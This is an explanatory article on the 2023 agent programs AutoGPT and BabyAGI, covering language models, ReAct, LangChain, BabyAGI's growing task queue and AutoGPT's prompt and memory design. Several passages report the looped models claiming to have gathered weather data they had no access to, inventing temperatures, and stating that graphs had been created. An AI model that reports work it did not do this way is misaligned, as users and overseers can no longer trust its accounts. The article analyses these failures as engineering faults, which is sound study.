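# AutoGPT, BabyAGI and the task-creating agent loops of 2023

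## Language models, prompts and agent loops before April 2023

AutoGPT and BabyAGI are open-source programs that two developers, working independently, published within days of each other in spring 2023. Each program took a goal from its user and sent it to a language model, typically OpenAI's GPT-4 or the older GPT-3.5. It then carried out the step the model proposed, sent the result back in a new request, and repeated the process with little or no human help. AutoGPT soon topped the trending list on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and by 15 April Kahn (2023), in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*, described Silicon Valley as "abuzz". That month, however, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *On AutoGPT* that the program tended to get distracted, confused or caught in a loop and to leave things half-finished, though some users found it good for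 market research.

The design of AutoGPT and BabyAGI outlasted their popularity. The programmer Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, defines an agent as a language model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", and the coding agents of 2026 fit that definition. The two programs were an early public trial of the same design with a much weaker model.

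### What a language model does with a prompt

A language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it on a huge collection of documents by having it repeatedly predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. In *How coding agents work*, Willison gives the example of "the cat sat on the", to which a model will almost certainly add "mat". Given a longer text, a model can produce an essay or a working computer program in the same way.

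OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes GPT-4 as a model of this kind, which the company then trained further using human feedback on its answers. This second stage of training makes a model far more likely to answer a question. Without it, the model may follow the question with anything that could plausibly come next in a document, including more questions.

A prompt is the text sent to a language model in one request. In a chatbot conversation, the software lays out everything the user and the chatbot have written so far as a prompt, like a script, and the model writes the chatbot's next reply.

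The model does nothing between requests and retains no information from one to the next. OpenAI's developer guide, *Conversation state*, calls each request "independent and stateless". A chatbot seems to remember what a user told it a minute ago only because the software resends the whole conversation with every new message. Using GPT-4 doesn't change the model itself either, and OpenAI acknowledged that it "does not learn from experience". The model therefore has no record of a mistake made in an earlier request unless a person or program writes it into the prompt.

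A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can process in one request, counting the prompt (instructions, history and documents) and the reply. GPT-4 launched with a window of 8,192 tokens, or about 6,000 words by OpenAI's rule of thumb that a token is three-quarters of an English word. There was also a 32,768-token version at launch, enough for about 50 pages of text, but few people had access to it.

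Developers reached the model through a paid API (application programming interface), which let their programs send it requests over the internet. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-4*, listed a price of 3 cents per thousand tokens of prompt and 6 cents per thousand tokens of answer. A request that nearly filled the window, with 7,000 tokens in and 1,000 out, cost 27 cents. That was trivial for one question, but a program that sent requests all night could run up a large bill.

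### How a loop turns answers into actions

A language model outputs only text, so ordinary software around it, called the scaffold, has to do things like open a web page or save a file. A developer writes functions for the scaffold, called tools, and describes them in the prompt. In Willison's example, the prompt contains an instruction to write the name of a weather tool and a city, between special markers, whenever the answer requires the weather. Given a question about San Francisco, the model produces the marked text. The scaffold finds the markers, runs the weather function, and sends a new prompt that contains everything so far plus the result, "61°, Partly cloudy". The model can then answer the question.

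An agent loop is a scaffold that keeps doing this. In outline:

```
history = [objective, descriptions of tools]      # scaffold
while not finished(history):                      # scaffold
    answer  = model(history)                      # MODEL
    result  = run_tool(answer)                    # scaffold
    history = history + [answer, result]          # scaffold
```

The objective is the goal the user sets at the start, and the program does not change it. Only the third line calls the model, which keeps no memory between calls. The agent persists from one step to the next only through the variable `history` and the `while` statement, both of which are plain code. The scaffold's author also decides which tools exist, whether a person must approve each action before it runs, and what counts as finished. AutoGPT required approval by default, but its "continuous mode" ran every command without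 approval.

The outline hides a difficulty, which is that `history` grows. Suppose each step adds 500 tokens. GPT-4's original window is then full after 16 steps, even if the instructions take up no room at all. The bill grows faster than the history does, because the scaffold pays for the whole of it again at every step. After *n* steps of *k* tokens each it has sent

*k* + 2*k* + … + *nk* = *kn*(*n* + 1)/2

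tokens of prompt. For 16 steps of 500 tokens that comes to 68,000 tokens, or about $2.04 at the launch price, to process a history only 8,000 tokens long.

One way around the limit is to keep the history outside the prompt and put back only the parts that seem relevant. A vector store is a database built for this. A separate model converts each stored text into an embedding, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. When the scaffold needs background for a new step, it converts a description of that step in the same way, and the database returns the few stored texts whose numbers are closest. The scaffold adds these to the prompt. Anything the search misses is absent from that request, however important it is. Both AutoGPT and BabyAGI used such memory, often through a commercial service called Pinecone, though *The Anatomy of Autonomy*, an article in the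 AI engineering newsletter Latent Space, questioned why people needed it to store "like 10 things".

### ReAct and LangChain

The loop predates 2023. Its best-known source is *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), which researchers at Princeton and Google published in October 2022. The method is named for its mix of reasoning and acting, which earlier work had mostly treated separately. In chain-of-thought prompting, a model writes out its reasoning before it answers but cannot look anything up. Other systems had models issue actions without writing any reasoning in between.

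Yao and colleagues describe an agent that at step *t* has a context

*c*ₜ = (*o*₁, *a*₁, …, *o*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ),

the record of all its observations *o* and actions *a* up to that point, and must produce the next action from it. ReAct adds one kind of action to those that the environment allows: writing a passage of free text, which the paper calls a thought. A thought has no effect on the outside world and brings back no observation. It only lengthens the context, and so changes what the model is likely to write next. "I need to search x, find y, then find z" is a typical one.

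For factual questions, the scaffold offered three tools. One returned the first five sentences of a Wikipedia article, one found the next sentence on that page that contained a given phrase, and one submitted the final answer. The main experiments used Google's PaLM without retraining it. The researchers wrote a few worked examples by hand in the pattern of thought, action and observation, put them in the prompt, and let the model continue the pattern. They tried this on two sets of factual tasks (HotpotQA and FEVER), on text games set in a simulated household (ALFWorld) and on a mock shopping site (WebShop).

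| Percentage of tasks solved | ReAct | Acting only | Reasoning only |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions) | 27.4 | 25.7 | 29.4 |
| FEVER (checking claims) | 60.9 | 58.9 | 56.3 |
| ALFWorld (best of six prompts) | 71 | 45 | – |
| WebShop | 40.0 | 30.1 | – |

The gains were large in the two interactive settings and small or absent in the factual ones. Even the better WebShop result was well below the 59.6% of tasks that human experts solved.

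The paper also contains an early description of looping, the repetition of the same or equivalent steps without progress, for which AutoGPT later became notorious. Yao and colleagues attributed 47% of a sample of failed HotpotQA runs to faulty reasoning. In these runs, the model often repeated its previous thoughts and actions and never got out of the cycle. They suspected that the looping might occur because they always took the most probable next token. Another 23% of the failures came from useless search results, which tended to derail the steps that followed.

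Researchers disagree about how much the written thoughts explain ReAct's success. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) varied the prompts and found that the gains came from the close resemblance between the worked examples and the task at hand, not from interleaving thoughts with actions or from the content of the thoughts. Even substituting synonyms could make the method perform worse. If that is right, ReAct's scores were a poor guide to how well a loop would handle an arbitrary goal from a user, for which nobody had written a matching example.

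ReAct also kept its model away from anything it could damage. The model could read Wikipedia but not edit it, and its purchases on WebShop were not real. The paper warned that connecting a language model to wider environments could lead it to take harmful actions. AutoGPT, released less than six months later, could browse the web and send tweets.

The method spread from a research paper to hobbyists largely through LangChain, a free Python package that the programmer Harrison Chase released on 24 October 2022. In *Reflections on Three Years of Building LangChain*, Chase (2025) recalled it as a side project of perhaps 800 lines that collected patterns seen in other people's experiments. Its basic unit was the chain, a fixed sequence of steps such as fetching a document, inserting it into a prompt and returning the model's summary. LangChain's *Announcing our $10M seed round led by Benchmark*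 (2023) called an agent a "dynamic chain", in which the model's output determined the sequence as it went along. The standard LangChain agent followed ReAct's pattern of thought, action and observation. Chase made no claim to have invented it, and Konwinski (2023), in *List of Autonomous LLM Agent Projects*, quoted his remark: "This is NOT a new idea, just a reframing".

Konwinski's list already had 13 entries when it was last updated, on 19 April 2023. They include OpenAI's plugins, which let ChatGPT use other companies' services, and Toolformer, a model that researchers at Meta and a Spanish university had trained to call a calculator and a search engine.

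### Long-term objectives and self-written tasks

AutoGPT and BabyAGI added little new engineering to this earlier work. Latent Space pointed out that neither project involved training a model or any other advance in machine learning. Both called existing models through existing APIs. They differed from earlier agents mainly in the goals people gave them. A ReAct agent received a question with an answer, or a household chore in a game that could detect when the chore was done. The first AutoGPT demonstration was an AI meant to develop and run businesses to increase its user's net worth, and Yohei Nakajima, BabyAGI's author, told his program to start and grow a mobile AI startup. Goals like these have no obvious last step, so the `finished` test in the outline above has little to check.

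An agent with long-term objectives also needs some way of deciding what to work on. In a technical comparison published in April 2023, LangChain identified such objectives as the main new element and traced the other changes to them: new kinds of planning, and a vector store for the record of past steps, which had become too long to send to the model in full. BabyAGI went furthest on planning. It kept a task queue, an ordered list of tasks to be carried out, and after each task it prompted the model to write new ones based on the objective and the latest result, a step called task creation. AutoGPT was not built around such a queue and prompted the model for one next command at a time.

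LangChain's developers had a practical reason to like BabyAGI's task queue. They had noticed, but not measured, that their ordinary agents could lose track of the original objective after a few steps of a long job. A written plan might prevent this gradual drift toward tasks that no longer serve the objective. But in BabyAGI the same model that drifted also wrote the plan, and Latent Space noted that Microsoft researchers had just named planning as a notable weakness of GPT-4.

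### The release of GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Subscribers to ChatGPT's paid tier could use it immediately, up to a usage cap, while developers who wanted API access joined a waiting list. GPT-4 scored in around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, where GPT-3.5 had scored in around the bottom 10%. In OpenAI's tests, it solved 67% of a set of short Python programming tasks, compared with 48% for GPT-3.5. Developers could also use a standing "system" message, separate from the user's text, to set the model's role and style and describe once how every answer should look. For people building scaffolds, this mattered as much as the improved performance.

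OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4 still made up facts and made simple reasoning errors. It could be confidently wrong and fail to double-check work where a mistake was likely, and it solved only 3 of 45 hard problems from the programming site LeetCode. When an agent loop runs unattended, no one checks each answer as a chat user can, so such errors go into the next prompt.

Outside testers ran an early version of GPT-4 in a simple loop before the model was released. AutoGPT appeared on 30 March, sixteen days after GPT-4's release, and BabyAGI on 2 April.

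## How BabyAGI turned one objective into a growing task list

Yohei Nakajima, who wrote BabyAGI, was a partner at Untapped Capital, an early-stage venture capital firm, and had never held a job as a software developer. In an interview with Fortune (2023), he traced the program to a trend called "HustleGPT", in which people treated ChatGPT as a startup co-founder and had it generate business ideas, write a business plan and draft marketing material. A person still had to read each answer and decide what to ask next. Nakajima thought a program might do that too, so that GPT-4 could run a company by itself.

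On 28 March 2023 he described a first version on Twitter as a "Task-driven Autonomous Agent". He also shared a document formatted as a research paper, *Task-driven Autonomous Agent Utilizing GPT-4, Pinecone, and LangChain for Diverse Applications*. According to a note at the top, GPT-4 wrote it from the program's code. The document has an abstract, a methodology and a long list of risks, but no experiments.

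Most of the listed risks, such as data leaks and biased output, would apply to almost any program built on a language model. One risk is specific to this design. If the program creates tasks faster than it completes them, the list may overload it. The document also discusses the paperclip maximizer, a thought experiment about an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which destroys humanity in the process. It describes a milder outcome for Nakajima's program, which could fixate on one task and waste money or other resources. It proposes a "security and safety agent" to check the program's inputs and outputs. The code that Nakajima released a few days later did not include one, and the overload problem appeared almost immediately.

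That release was a cut-down version of 140 lines, 105 of them code and the rest comments or blanks. Ecosyste.ms, a site that indexes open-source projects, dates the GitHub repository to 00:40 UTC on 3 April, which was the afternoon of 2 April in Seattle, where Nakajima lived. The script no longer used LangChain and needed only accounts with OpenAI and Pinecone. Its name came from people's reactions to the first version. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, usually meaning an AI that can do most of what people can. Nakajima said he did not mean to imply he had built one.

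### Three prompts and a queue

A BabyAGI user supplies an objective and a first task, usually some version of "Develop a task list". The program then repeats the following steps:

```
queue = [first_task]                                   # scaffold
while queue:                                           # scaffold
    task   = take_first(queue)                         # scaffold
    names  = search(store, objective)                  # scaffold
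    result = model(objective, names, task)             # MODEL: execution
    save(store, task, result)                          # scaffold
    new    = model(objective, task, result, queue)     # MODEL: task creation
    queue  = model(objective, queue + new)             # MODEL: prioritization
```

Nakajima called the three requests the execution agent, the task creation agent and the prioritization agent. All three go to the same model, so the "agents" differ only in their prompts.

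| Request | What the scaffold puts in the prompt | What it does with the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Objective, names of up to five finished tasks, current task | Saves it as the task's result |
| Task creation | Objective, latest result, the task that produced it, waiting tasks | Adds each new task to the end of the queue |
| Prioritization | Objective, all waiting tasks | Replaces the queue with the reordered list |

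Of the three prompts, only the execution prompt does any work on the objective. The scaffold accepts whatever text the model returns as the result, without checking whether the model has completed the task or only described how to complete it.

The scaffold then saves the result in the vector store and sends the task creation prompt, which instructs the model to write new tasks that are based on the latest result and do not overlap with those already waiting. Finally, it sends the prioritization prompt, which instructs the model to tidy and order the list with the objective in mind and includes the line "Do not remove any tasks."

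This arrangement avoids one drawback of the ReAct pattern, in which the scaffold resends a longer history at each step. BabyAGI builds each prompt afresh, and the execution prompt stays roughly the same length however long the program runs. But the other two prompts contain the whole queue, and the model has to rewrite the queue in full each time it reorders it. A long list therefore uses many tokens even if the program never gets to most of the tasks on it.

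### A weather report in three rounds

LangChain soon published an adaptation of BabyAGI that kept the same three prompts but replaced Pinecone with a free vector store. Its *BabyAGI User Guide* describes BabyAGI as an agent that can "generate and pretend to execute tasks". The guide's example has the objective "Write a weather report for SF today" and the first task "Make a todo list".

In the first round, the model answered with four steps: check the temperature range, gather temperature data, analyze the data and create a report, and publish the report. The scaffold passed this list to the task creation prompt as the result of the first task, rather than adding it directly to the queue. That round produced five similar tasks, which covered the day's temperature range, precipitation, writing the report, current conditions and publication.

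In the second round, the program took the first of these tasks, which was to gather data on the expected temperature range. The model had no access to weather data, but it replied that it had gathered the data and that temperatures would range from 55 to 68 degrees Fahrenheit. The program then prompted the model for new tasks and got five more: an average temperature, the probability of precipitation, weather warnings, historical patterns, and a comparison with the historical average. The precipitation task nearly duplicated one already in the queue, despite the instruction against overlap.

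In the third round, the program checked the current conditions. The model gave a temperature of 65 degrees with clear skies and an expected range of 60 to 70. The run then stopped because LangChain had set a limit of three rounds. According to a comment in the code, the program "will keep on going forever" without a limit.

| Tasks finished | Waiting tasks carried over | New tasks | Queue length | Tasks ahead of the report |
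|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 1 | – |
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 9 | 7 |

If the queue has *L* tasks before a round, and the model writes *k* new ones during it, then the length afterwards is

*L*(next) = *L* − 1 + *k*.

If the queue starts with one task and the model adds *k* new tasks every round, the queue holds 1 + *n*(*k* − 1) tasks after *n* rounds. With *k* = 5, as in this run, 41 tasks are waiting after ten rounds and 401 after a hundred. If the model adds one task per round, the queue stays the same length. It shrinks only when the model adds no tasks in a round or drops one while reordering the list.

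The task of creating the report was third in line after the first round and eighth after the second, so the second round left the program further from its objective. By the end it had sent the model nine requests, three in each round, without producing a report. A single prompt asking for the report would probably have produced one, although the weather in it would also have been made up.

### Why the queue kept growing

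LangChain's version is an adaptation, so these problems might not have come from Nakajima. But several programmers quoted his code at length in 2023, and their extracts show the same design. The fullest extract is in *babyagi 에 대해 알아보자* ("Let's find out about babyagi"), in which the Korean blogger hskimim (2023) went through the May version.

The loop in hskimim's listing ends only when the queue is empty. No step compares the results so far with the objective. The task creation prompt comes closest, since it contains both the objective and the latest result, but it instructs the model to create new tasks and doesn't instruct it to check first whether any are needed. In LangChain's version, the scaffold also turned every non-blank line of the model's reply into a task, so if the model had replied that nothing remained to be done, the scaffold would have added that sentence to the queue.

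In practice, people stopped the program themselves. Tom's Hardware's *How to Install and Use the BabyAGI Autonomous AI Agent* told readers they would have to, and its reviewer found the results "interesting but not always practical". Nakajima warned users that running the program continuously could lead to high API usage.

In a second LangChain example, *BabyAGI with Tools*, the developers replaced the execution prompt with a ReAct-style agent that could search the web and write to-do lists. They ran it with the same objective on 9 April 2023, a week after BabyAGI's release. The program had already met the objective by its second task, which produced a short but usable weather report giving San Francisco's temperature as 67 degrees, with winds of 10 to 15 miles an hour and a clear to partly cloudy sky.

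The scaffold saved the result and prompted the model for more tasks. The model wrote ten, seven of which were to include data from yet another source, such as nearby cities, local meteorologists or satellite images. The queue had grown from one task to nine after the first round and now reached 18. The next task was "Research current weather conditions in San Francisco", so the agent searched for the current weather for the third time in three tasks. With access to real data, the agent no longer made up the weather, but its queue grew faster than before.

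The instruction not to remove tasks, which is in the prioritization prompt of every version of the code quoted here, made this worse. It protects necessary steps from being deleted by mistake, but it also keeps tasks on the list after a result has made them pointless. In the web-search run, eight of the tasks still waiting after the report existed dated from the first to-do list, including tasks to write the report's introduction and to summarize, proofread and submit the report.

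hskimim expected the growth to slow down by itself. New tasks must not overlap with waiting ones, so as the list gets longer the model should find fewer things to add, though hskimim thought this might take many rounds. That is reasonable if an objective breaks down into a limited number of distinct tasks. But a model can nearly always vary a task slightly, and BabyAGI had only the model's own judgment of what counted as an overlap. In another weather run, from LangChain's *BabyAGI*, a guide to the JavaScript version of the program, the list included separate tasks to check the forecast for the next 24 hours, 48 hours, 72 hours, week, month and three months. The last item on it was the objective itself, "Write a weather report for SF today".

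The queue did not grow in every run, partly because the program sometimes lost tasks:

| Run | Web search | Queue length after each completed task |
|---|---|---|
| Weather report, Python | No | 5, 9 |
| Weather report, Python | Yes | 9, 18 |
| Weather report, JavaScript | No | 11, 11 |
| Short weather report, JavaScript | Yes | 8, 12, 12, 12, 11, 10, 9, 8, 6 |
| "Solve world hunger", Nakajima's code | No | 5, 4, 4 |

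In the third of these runs, the queue had 11 tasks both before and after the second round, but most of them were different. Eight of the ten tasks still waiting had disappeared, including all the forecasts and the check for weather warnings. The prompt included the instruction "Do not remove any tasks", but the scaffold did not enforce it. It discarded the old list regardless of what the model returned, without comparing it with the new one.

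The world hunger run is from a Japanese user's blog post, *BabyAGIを触って、ソースを読んでみる* ("Trying BabyAGI and reading its source"), and used Nakajima's own program with GPT-3.5. In this run, tasks probably disappeared because of a length limit. The lists after the second and third tasks end mid-sentence, one of them with "a system for efficient and effective". *通过prompt和context约束GPT4*, a Chinese walk-through of the early code, shows that replies had a default limit of 100 tokens, or about 75 words, which is roughly the length at which the lists break off. If this is the explanation, a setting meant to limit the length of answers was also deleting the tasks the model had ranked last.

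By May, Nakajima had raised the limit to 2,000 tokens, which left room for a much longer queue. For GPT-3.5, the new code also cut every prompt to its first 2,000 tokens, and the prioritization prompt listed the waiting tasks before the objective. At 15 tokens per task, about 130 tasks would fill those 2,000 tokens. With five new tasks a round, the queue would reach that length after about 33 rounds, and from then on the model would be ranking tasks without the objective in its prompt.

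The May version also defined priority for the first time, placing tasks first if they were prerequisites for others or more essential to the objective. This rule is sensible for a fixed list, but in a growing queue it tends to push the final product to the back. A report depends on research, so any new research task can go ahead of it, and the program reaches the report only after the model stops suggesting preparatory tasks. In LangChain's first run, the report slipped from third place to eighth even without this rule.

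A later version of Nakajima's code, which *BabyAGI源码解读(2)* goes through line by line, gave the model an explicit way to add no tasks (*k* = 0). If it had no new tasks, it was to answer "There are no tasks to add at this time." The scaffold left that sentence out of the queue and printed "Done." once the queue was empty. But the only result in the prompt was the latest one, which is rarely enough to tell whether work that takes several steps is finished.

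### Invented weather and missing results

The two temperature ranges in LangChain's first run, 55 to 68 degrees and then 60 to 70, show two separate faults. First, the model made the numbers up. It could carry out tasks only by writing text, and a plausible continuation of a prompt about gathering weather data is a claim that the data has been gathered. When LangChain's developers added web search, they wrote that the earlier execution step "just … made stuff up". Nakajima's release had the same limitation. hskimim noted that it could not use tools such as Google search unless the user combined it with LangChain.

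In the JavaScript example without search, when the task was to check the temperature, the model wrote that it would use an online weather service. It could not do so, and gave no temperature. The scaffold recorded this reply as a result, marked the task as finished and moved on. In the next task, the model reported a UV index of 5 and gave advice about sunscreen.

The other fault is that the second temperature range did not even match the first, because the execution prompt contained only the names of earlier tasks. The scaffold searches the vector store for the results closest to the objective, but then returns the names of the tasks that produced them. In the third round, the prompt therefore listed the task of gathering data on the temperature range but not the range itself, so the model made up another.

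Nakajima's code works the same way. hskimim's listing saves each task's name and result, but the function that reads them back returns only the name, as hskimim noted in a comment. The paper that GPT-4 wrote about the first version describes Pinecone as storing and retrieving task results along with descriptions and constraints. In the released program, however, each result went into only one later prompt, the task creation request that immediately followed.

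Even if the weather run had reached the queued task "Analyze the data and create a weather report", the prompt would have contained the names of up to five finished tasks but no data. The model would have had to invent the report's contents, including any facts that earlier rounds had already found.

The same effect appears on a larger scale in the world hunger log. Before the first task ran, the prompt already listed five "previously completed tasks", presumably left in Pinecone by an earlier run with the same objective. Four were research tasks on food banks, food cooperatives, community gardens and sustainable agriculture, but the prompt contained none of their findings. In the next round, the model treated the task names as evidence and wrote that, based on the completed tasks, it was "clear" that food banks, cooperatives and community gardens can help with food insecurity.

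The scaffold also searched for the same objective every time, rather than for the task at hand, so a task about trade policy and a task about school meals would bring back much the same list. hskimim took this to be a deliberate way to keep the program close to what the user had asked for, and it may have done that to some extent. But it also meant that the memory could not supply what a particular task needed, even if the program had returned results and not just names.

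The program could also repeat finished tasks. The task creation prompt listed the waiting tasks but not the completed ones, so its rule against overlap did not cover work already done. In the longest of LangChain's weather runs, the program researched San Francisco's average wind speed over the past month as both its fifth and tenth tasks, getting 3.2 metres per second the first time and 2.7 the second. Web search was available throughout. The run's first result already read like a complete short weather report, but the program carried out nine more tasks. Two of them were to create graphs, which it had no tool to draw. It returned a caption for the first and, for the second, a statement that the reader could see the data "in the graph created".

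### BabyCatAGI and the later versions

Nakajima deliberately kept the core program simple and tried out larger changes in separate versions. The most informative of these was BabyCatAGI, which was about 300 lines long. E2B, a company that provides infrastructure for AI agents, lists how BabyCatAGI differed from the original, and the changes correspond closely to the faults in the weather runs.

The main difference is that task creation runs only once. The model writes a list of tasks at the start, and the program works through it. A list of *L* tasks has *L* − *n* left after *n* rounds, so the program always ends, whatever the model writes in its results. Each task also lists the earlier tasks it depends on, and the scaffold adds their results to the task's prompt. GPT-4's paper had suggested a version of this as a future improvement, mainly so that independent tasks could run at the same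 time.

BabyCatAGI also had a search tool, which found web pages, split their text into pieces and extracted the relevant information. At the end, the program combined the results into a summary report. In a design like this, the weather example needs only two tasks, a search for today's weather in San Francisco and a report that depends on the search result.

These changes removed the feature that had set BabyAGI apart. The original could, in principle, use the result of its fourth task to create a fifth that nobody had foreseen. BabyCatAGI fixed its plan before running any tasks, so a mistake in the plan stayed there to the end. That is a loss for an open-ended goal such as running a company, which was Nakajima's starting point. For a report with a clear end, the runs above suggest the change was worthwhile, since almost all the tasks BabyAGI added along the way were repetitions or embellishments.

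In September 2024, Nakajima moved the original program to an archive and used the BabyAGI name for a different project. He wrote in its introduction that earlier attempts to expand the program had convinced him that the best route to a general agent was "to build the simplest thing that can build itself". The new version builds up a library of functions, which are small pieces of working code, and keeps them in a database that records which ones depend on which others.

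Given a request, such as fetching a sports score and emailing it to someone, the program first has a model decide whether an existing function can do the job. If not, the model splits the job into smaller reusable parts and writes the missing code, which the program saves for later requests. The program also logs each function it runs, with the inputs, outputs and any errors. In the 2023 design, the result of a task was text, and a false report of having checked the weather looks much like a true one. A function that fails to fetch the weather will often produce an error.

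Task creation remained in one experimental feature, `self_build`. The user describes a type of person, such as a salesperson at a software company, and chooses how many tasks to generate. The model writes tasks that such a person might give an assistant, and the program builds functions to handle them. The results do not lead to new tasks, so the total stays fixed. Nakajima described the experimental features as drafts that needed significant improvement and might not work as intended.

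He discussed how the program had evolved in an October 2024 interview, published in Every's *Transcript of ‘Building AI That Builds Itself’* (2024). By then he was also building Ditto, a separate coding agent, which he used during the interview to make a Snake game. He worked on BabyAGI alone, on nights and weekends, and told visitors to its page that it was a way to share ideas and not meant for production use. When Ecosyste.ms last collected data on the repository, in May 2025, it had more than 21,000 GitHub stars, and its code had last changed on 6 November 2024.

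## How AutoGPT let a model choose its next command

AutoGPT used one main prompt and kept no task list. At each step, its scaffold asked a large language model (LLM) for a single next command, ran it, and asked again with the result added. AutoGPT's documentation describes the concept as fairly simple: "let an LLM decide what to do over and over". BabyAGI, which came out three days later, kept a task list and divided the work among three prompts.

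Toran Bruce Richards, the founder and lead developer of Significant Gravitas, wrote AutoGPT and uploaded it to GitHub on 30 March 2023 under the name "Auto-GPT". Kahn reported that the Edinburgh company sought to apply techniques from video games to other fields.

GitHub users can star a project to bookmark it, and the number of stars is a rough measure of interest. Xiao's *Auto-GPT Unmasked* (2023), published on 13 April by the AI company Jina AI, counted 44,000 stars for AutoGPT in seven days. The newsletter sudoapps soon reported 101,000, and that summer Grootendorst's *Decoding Auto-GPT* reported more than 140,000. AI Engineer's *AutoGPT* (2026), a company profile on a conference organizer's website, reported about 186,900 in August 2026, so roughly three quarters of the stars date from the first few months.

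Starring a project takes one click, so a star is weak evidence that the program worked for the person who gave it. Kahn mentioned people who had used AutoGPT to research new products and prepare for podcasts. In mid-2023 the project's front page described AutoGPT as "just an experiment" that might not perform well in complex business settings, and asked users to share their results if it did.

### What the prompt contained

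In April 2023, Latent Space counted 7,300 lines of code in AutoGPT, compared with fewer than 150 in BabyAGI's first release. But the instructions that made the model act as an agent took up only about a page of English, which the scaffold sent as the system message with every request.

In one of the earliest versions, this text addressed the model as "Entrepreneur-GTP" [sic] and set two goals, "Increase net worth" and "Develop and manage businesses autonomously". One draft opened with a current balance of $100 and warned that nothing would happen unless the model used one of the available commands. It also ruled out high-level tasks like creating a home page and told the model to "always specify the exact code". BabyAGI's execution prompt had no equivalent instructions, and in the weather runs the model often described work or claimed to have done it.

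Later versions let the user define an agent to replace the entrepreneur. The program asked for a name, a role and up to five goals, saved them in a settings file, and offered to reuse them next time. By the summer, a user could type a single sentence and have GPT-4 write the rest. In Grootendorst's example, a request for a vegan chocolate recipe became an agent named RecipeGPT, with a description and a list of goals. This was a form of task creation that took place before the first command.

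The rest of the system message was largely the same for every user. The spring 2023 prompt code of AutoGPT has four standard parts:

| Part | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Constraints | A short-term memory of about 4,000 words; no user assistance; no commands outside the list; advice on recalling past events and on slow commands |
| Commands | Twenty that are always present and up to four that depend on the user's settings |
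| Resources | Internet access, long-term memory, agents running on GPT-3.5 for simple tasks, file output |
| Performance evaluation | Four instructions to review past actions, criticize them and save steps |

The early version set the memory limit at 6,000 words, which by OpenAI's rule of thumb would have filled GPT-4's 8,192-token window. The later limit of 4,000 words, about 5,300 tokens, left some room for the reply. The prompt also advised the model to save important information to files immediately because its short-term memory was short.

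The commands covered web searches, questions about a web page, reading and writing files, copying code repositories from GitHub, analyzing and testing code, running Python programs, generating images and sending tweets. A user could also permit downloads and shell commands, which control the computer's operating system directly. The scaffold left these out of the prompt unless the settings allowed them. The early version's command for registering accounts on websites was no longer listed. One command did nothing, and another, which the code added to the list twice, declared the task complete.

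The performance evaluation part contained instructions for the model to "constructively self-criticize" its behavior constantly and to finish in as few steps as possible, because every command had a cost. The prompt code included no prices or running total, so the line about cost was only general encouragement to be economical. sudoapps was unsure whether the self-evaluation lines improved the output, but thought the line about cost made sense.

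The system message ended with a fixed JSON format for the model's reply. JSON is a standard way of laying out data so that programs can read it. LangChain, which built its own version of AutoGPT, published the format in full. The first half held the model's thoughts in five fields: the thought itself, the reasoning behind it, a short bulleted plan, constructive self-criticism, and a summary to say to the user. The second half held the command and its arguments, such as a search query. Grootendorst identified this as the ReAct pattern with criticism added.

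The order of the thoughts and the command matters because a language model writes its reply from beginning to end. In the earliest versions, the model wrote the command first, so the thoughts that followed could justify the choice but not improve it. When the thoughts come first, they are part of the text the model works from when it writes the command.

### A plan that the scaffold does not follow

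In outline, the program works like this:

```
rules = [name, role, goals, constraints, commands, format]   # scaffold
while True:                                                  # scaffold
    memories = search(store, history)                        # scaffold
    reply = model(rules, memories, history, "next command?") # MODEL
    if not continuous_mode:                                  # scaffold
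        ask_user_to_approve(reply)                           # scaffold
    if reply.command == "task_complete":                     # scaffold
        stop()                                               # scaffold
    result = run(reply.command)                              # scaffold
    history = most_recent(history + [reply, result])         # scaffold
    save(store, [reply, result])                             # scaffold
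```

AutoGPT's closest equivalent to BabyAGI's queue is the plan field, which the model rewrites in every reply. The plan stays at about three or four bullet points, so it doesn't grow faster than the program can work through it. The model can also drop a step as soon as a result makes it unnecessary.

The scaffold acts only on the command. It shows the plan to the user and keeps it as text in the history, but doesn't check that the command carries out a step of the plan or that the new plan follows from the last one. It also doesn't mark steps as finished. The reply format has a field for planned steps but none for completed ones, so the model has to work out what it has already done from the history each time.

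The model also decided when to stop, by choosing the "task complete" command, though the user could quit at any time. BabyAGI's loop ended when its queue was empty, which seldom happened. The command gave AutoGPT a way to finish a job with a clear end, but a goal such as increasing net worth has no particular step at which choosing it would be correct.

### Memory and sub-agents

Two of AutoGPT's three kinds of memory were the conversation so far and the files the model wrote. The scaffold resent the conversation with each request, up to the token limit. The model could reread a file if it chose the right command and file name.

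The third was a vector store. In the earliest versions, the model managed long-term memory itself, with commands to add, overwrite and delete entries. By the time sudoapps examined the code, the scaffold managed it automatically. It saved the text of each step, either locally or in a Pinecone, Redis or Milvus database, and retrieved the entries closest to the current session for the next prompt. LangChain's version introduced them with the words "This reminds you of these events from your past".

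AutoGPT used recent text to search its memories, so writing about an event similar to a past one could change which memories it retrieved. This explains one of the odder constraints, which advised the model to think about similar events if it was unsure how it had done something.

AutoGPT's memory was more useful than BabyAGI's in one respect, because it returned the contents of earlier steps and not just their names. But the stored text included the model's complete replies. In a weather run that LangChain printed, the first memory returned was an earlier reply that began by stating the model's next step. Old statements about the next step could therefore reappear in the prompt many steps later, next to the results of more recent commands.

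Grootendorst describes another version in which the model also wrote a running summary of its actions. On the first step, when there was nothing to summarize, the summary read "I was created". A summary is shorter than the replies it replaces, but it requires another request and loses any details the model leaves out.

Xiao thought the databases were overkill. They are designed to search huge collections quickly, and AutoGPT's collections were tiny. Xiao estimated that an ordinary program could compare a query with 10,000 stored texts in less than a second, while a single request to GPT-4 took about ten seconds. A faster search would hardly have made a noticeable difference.

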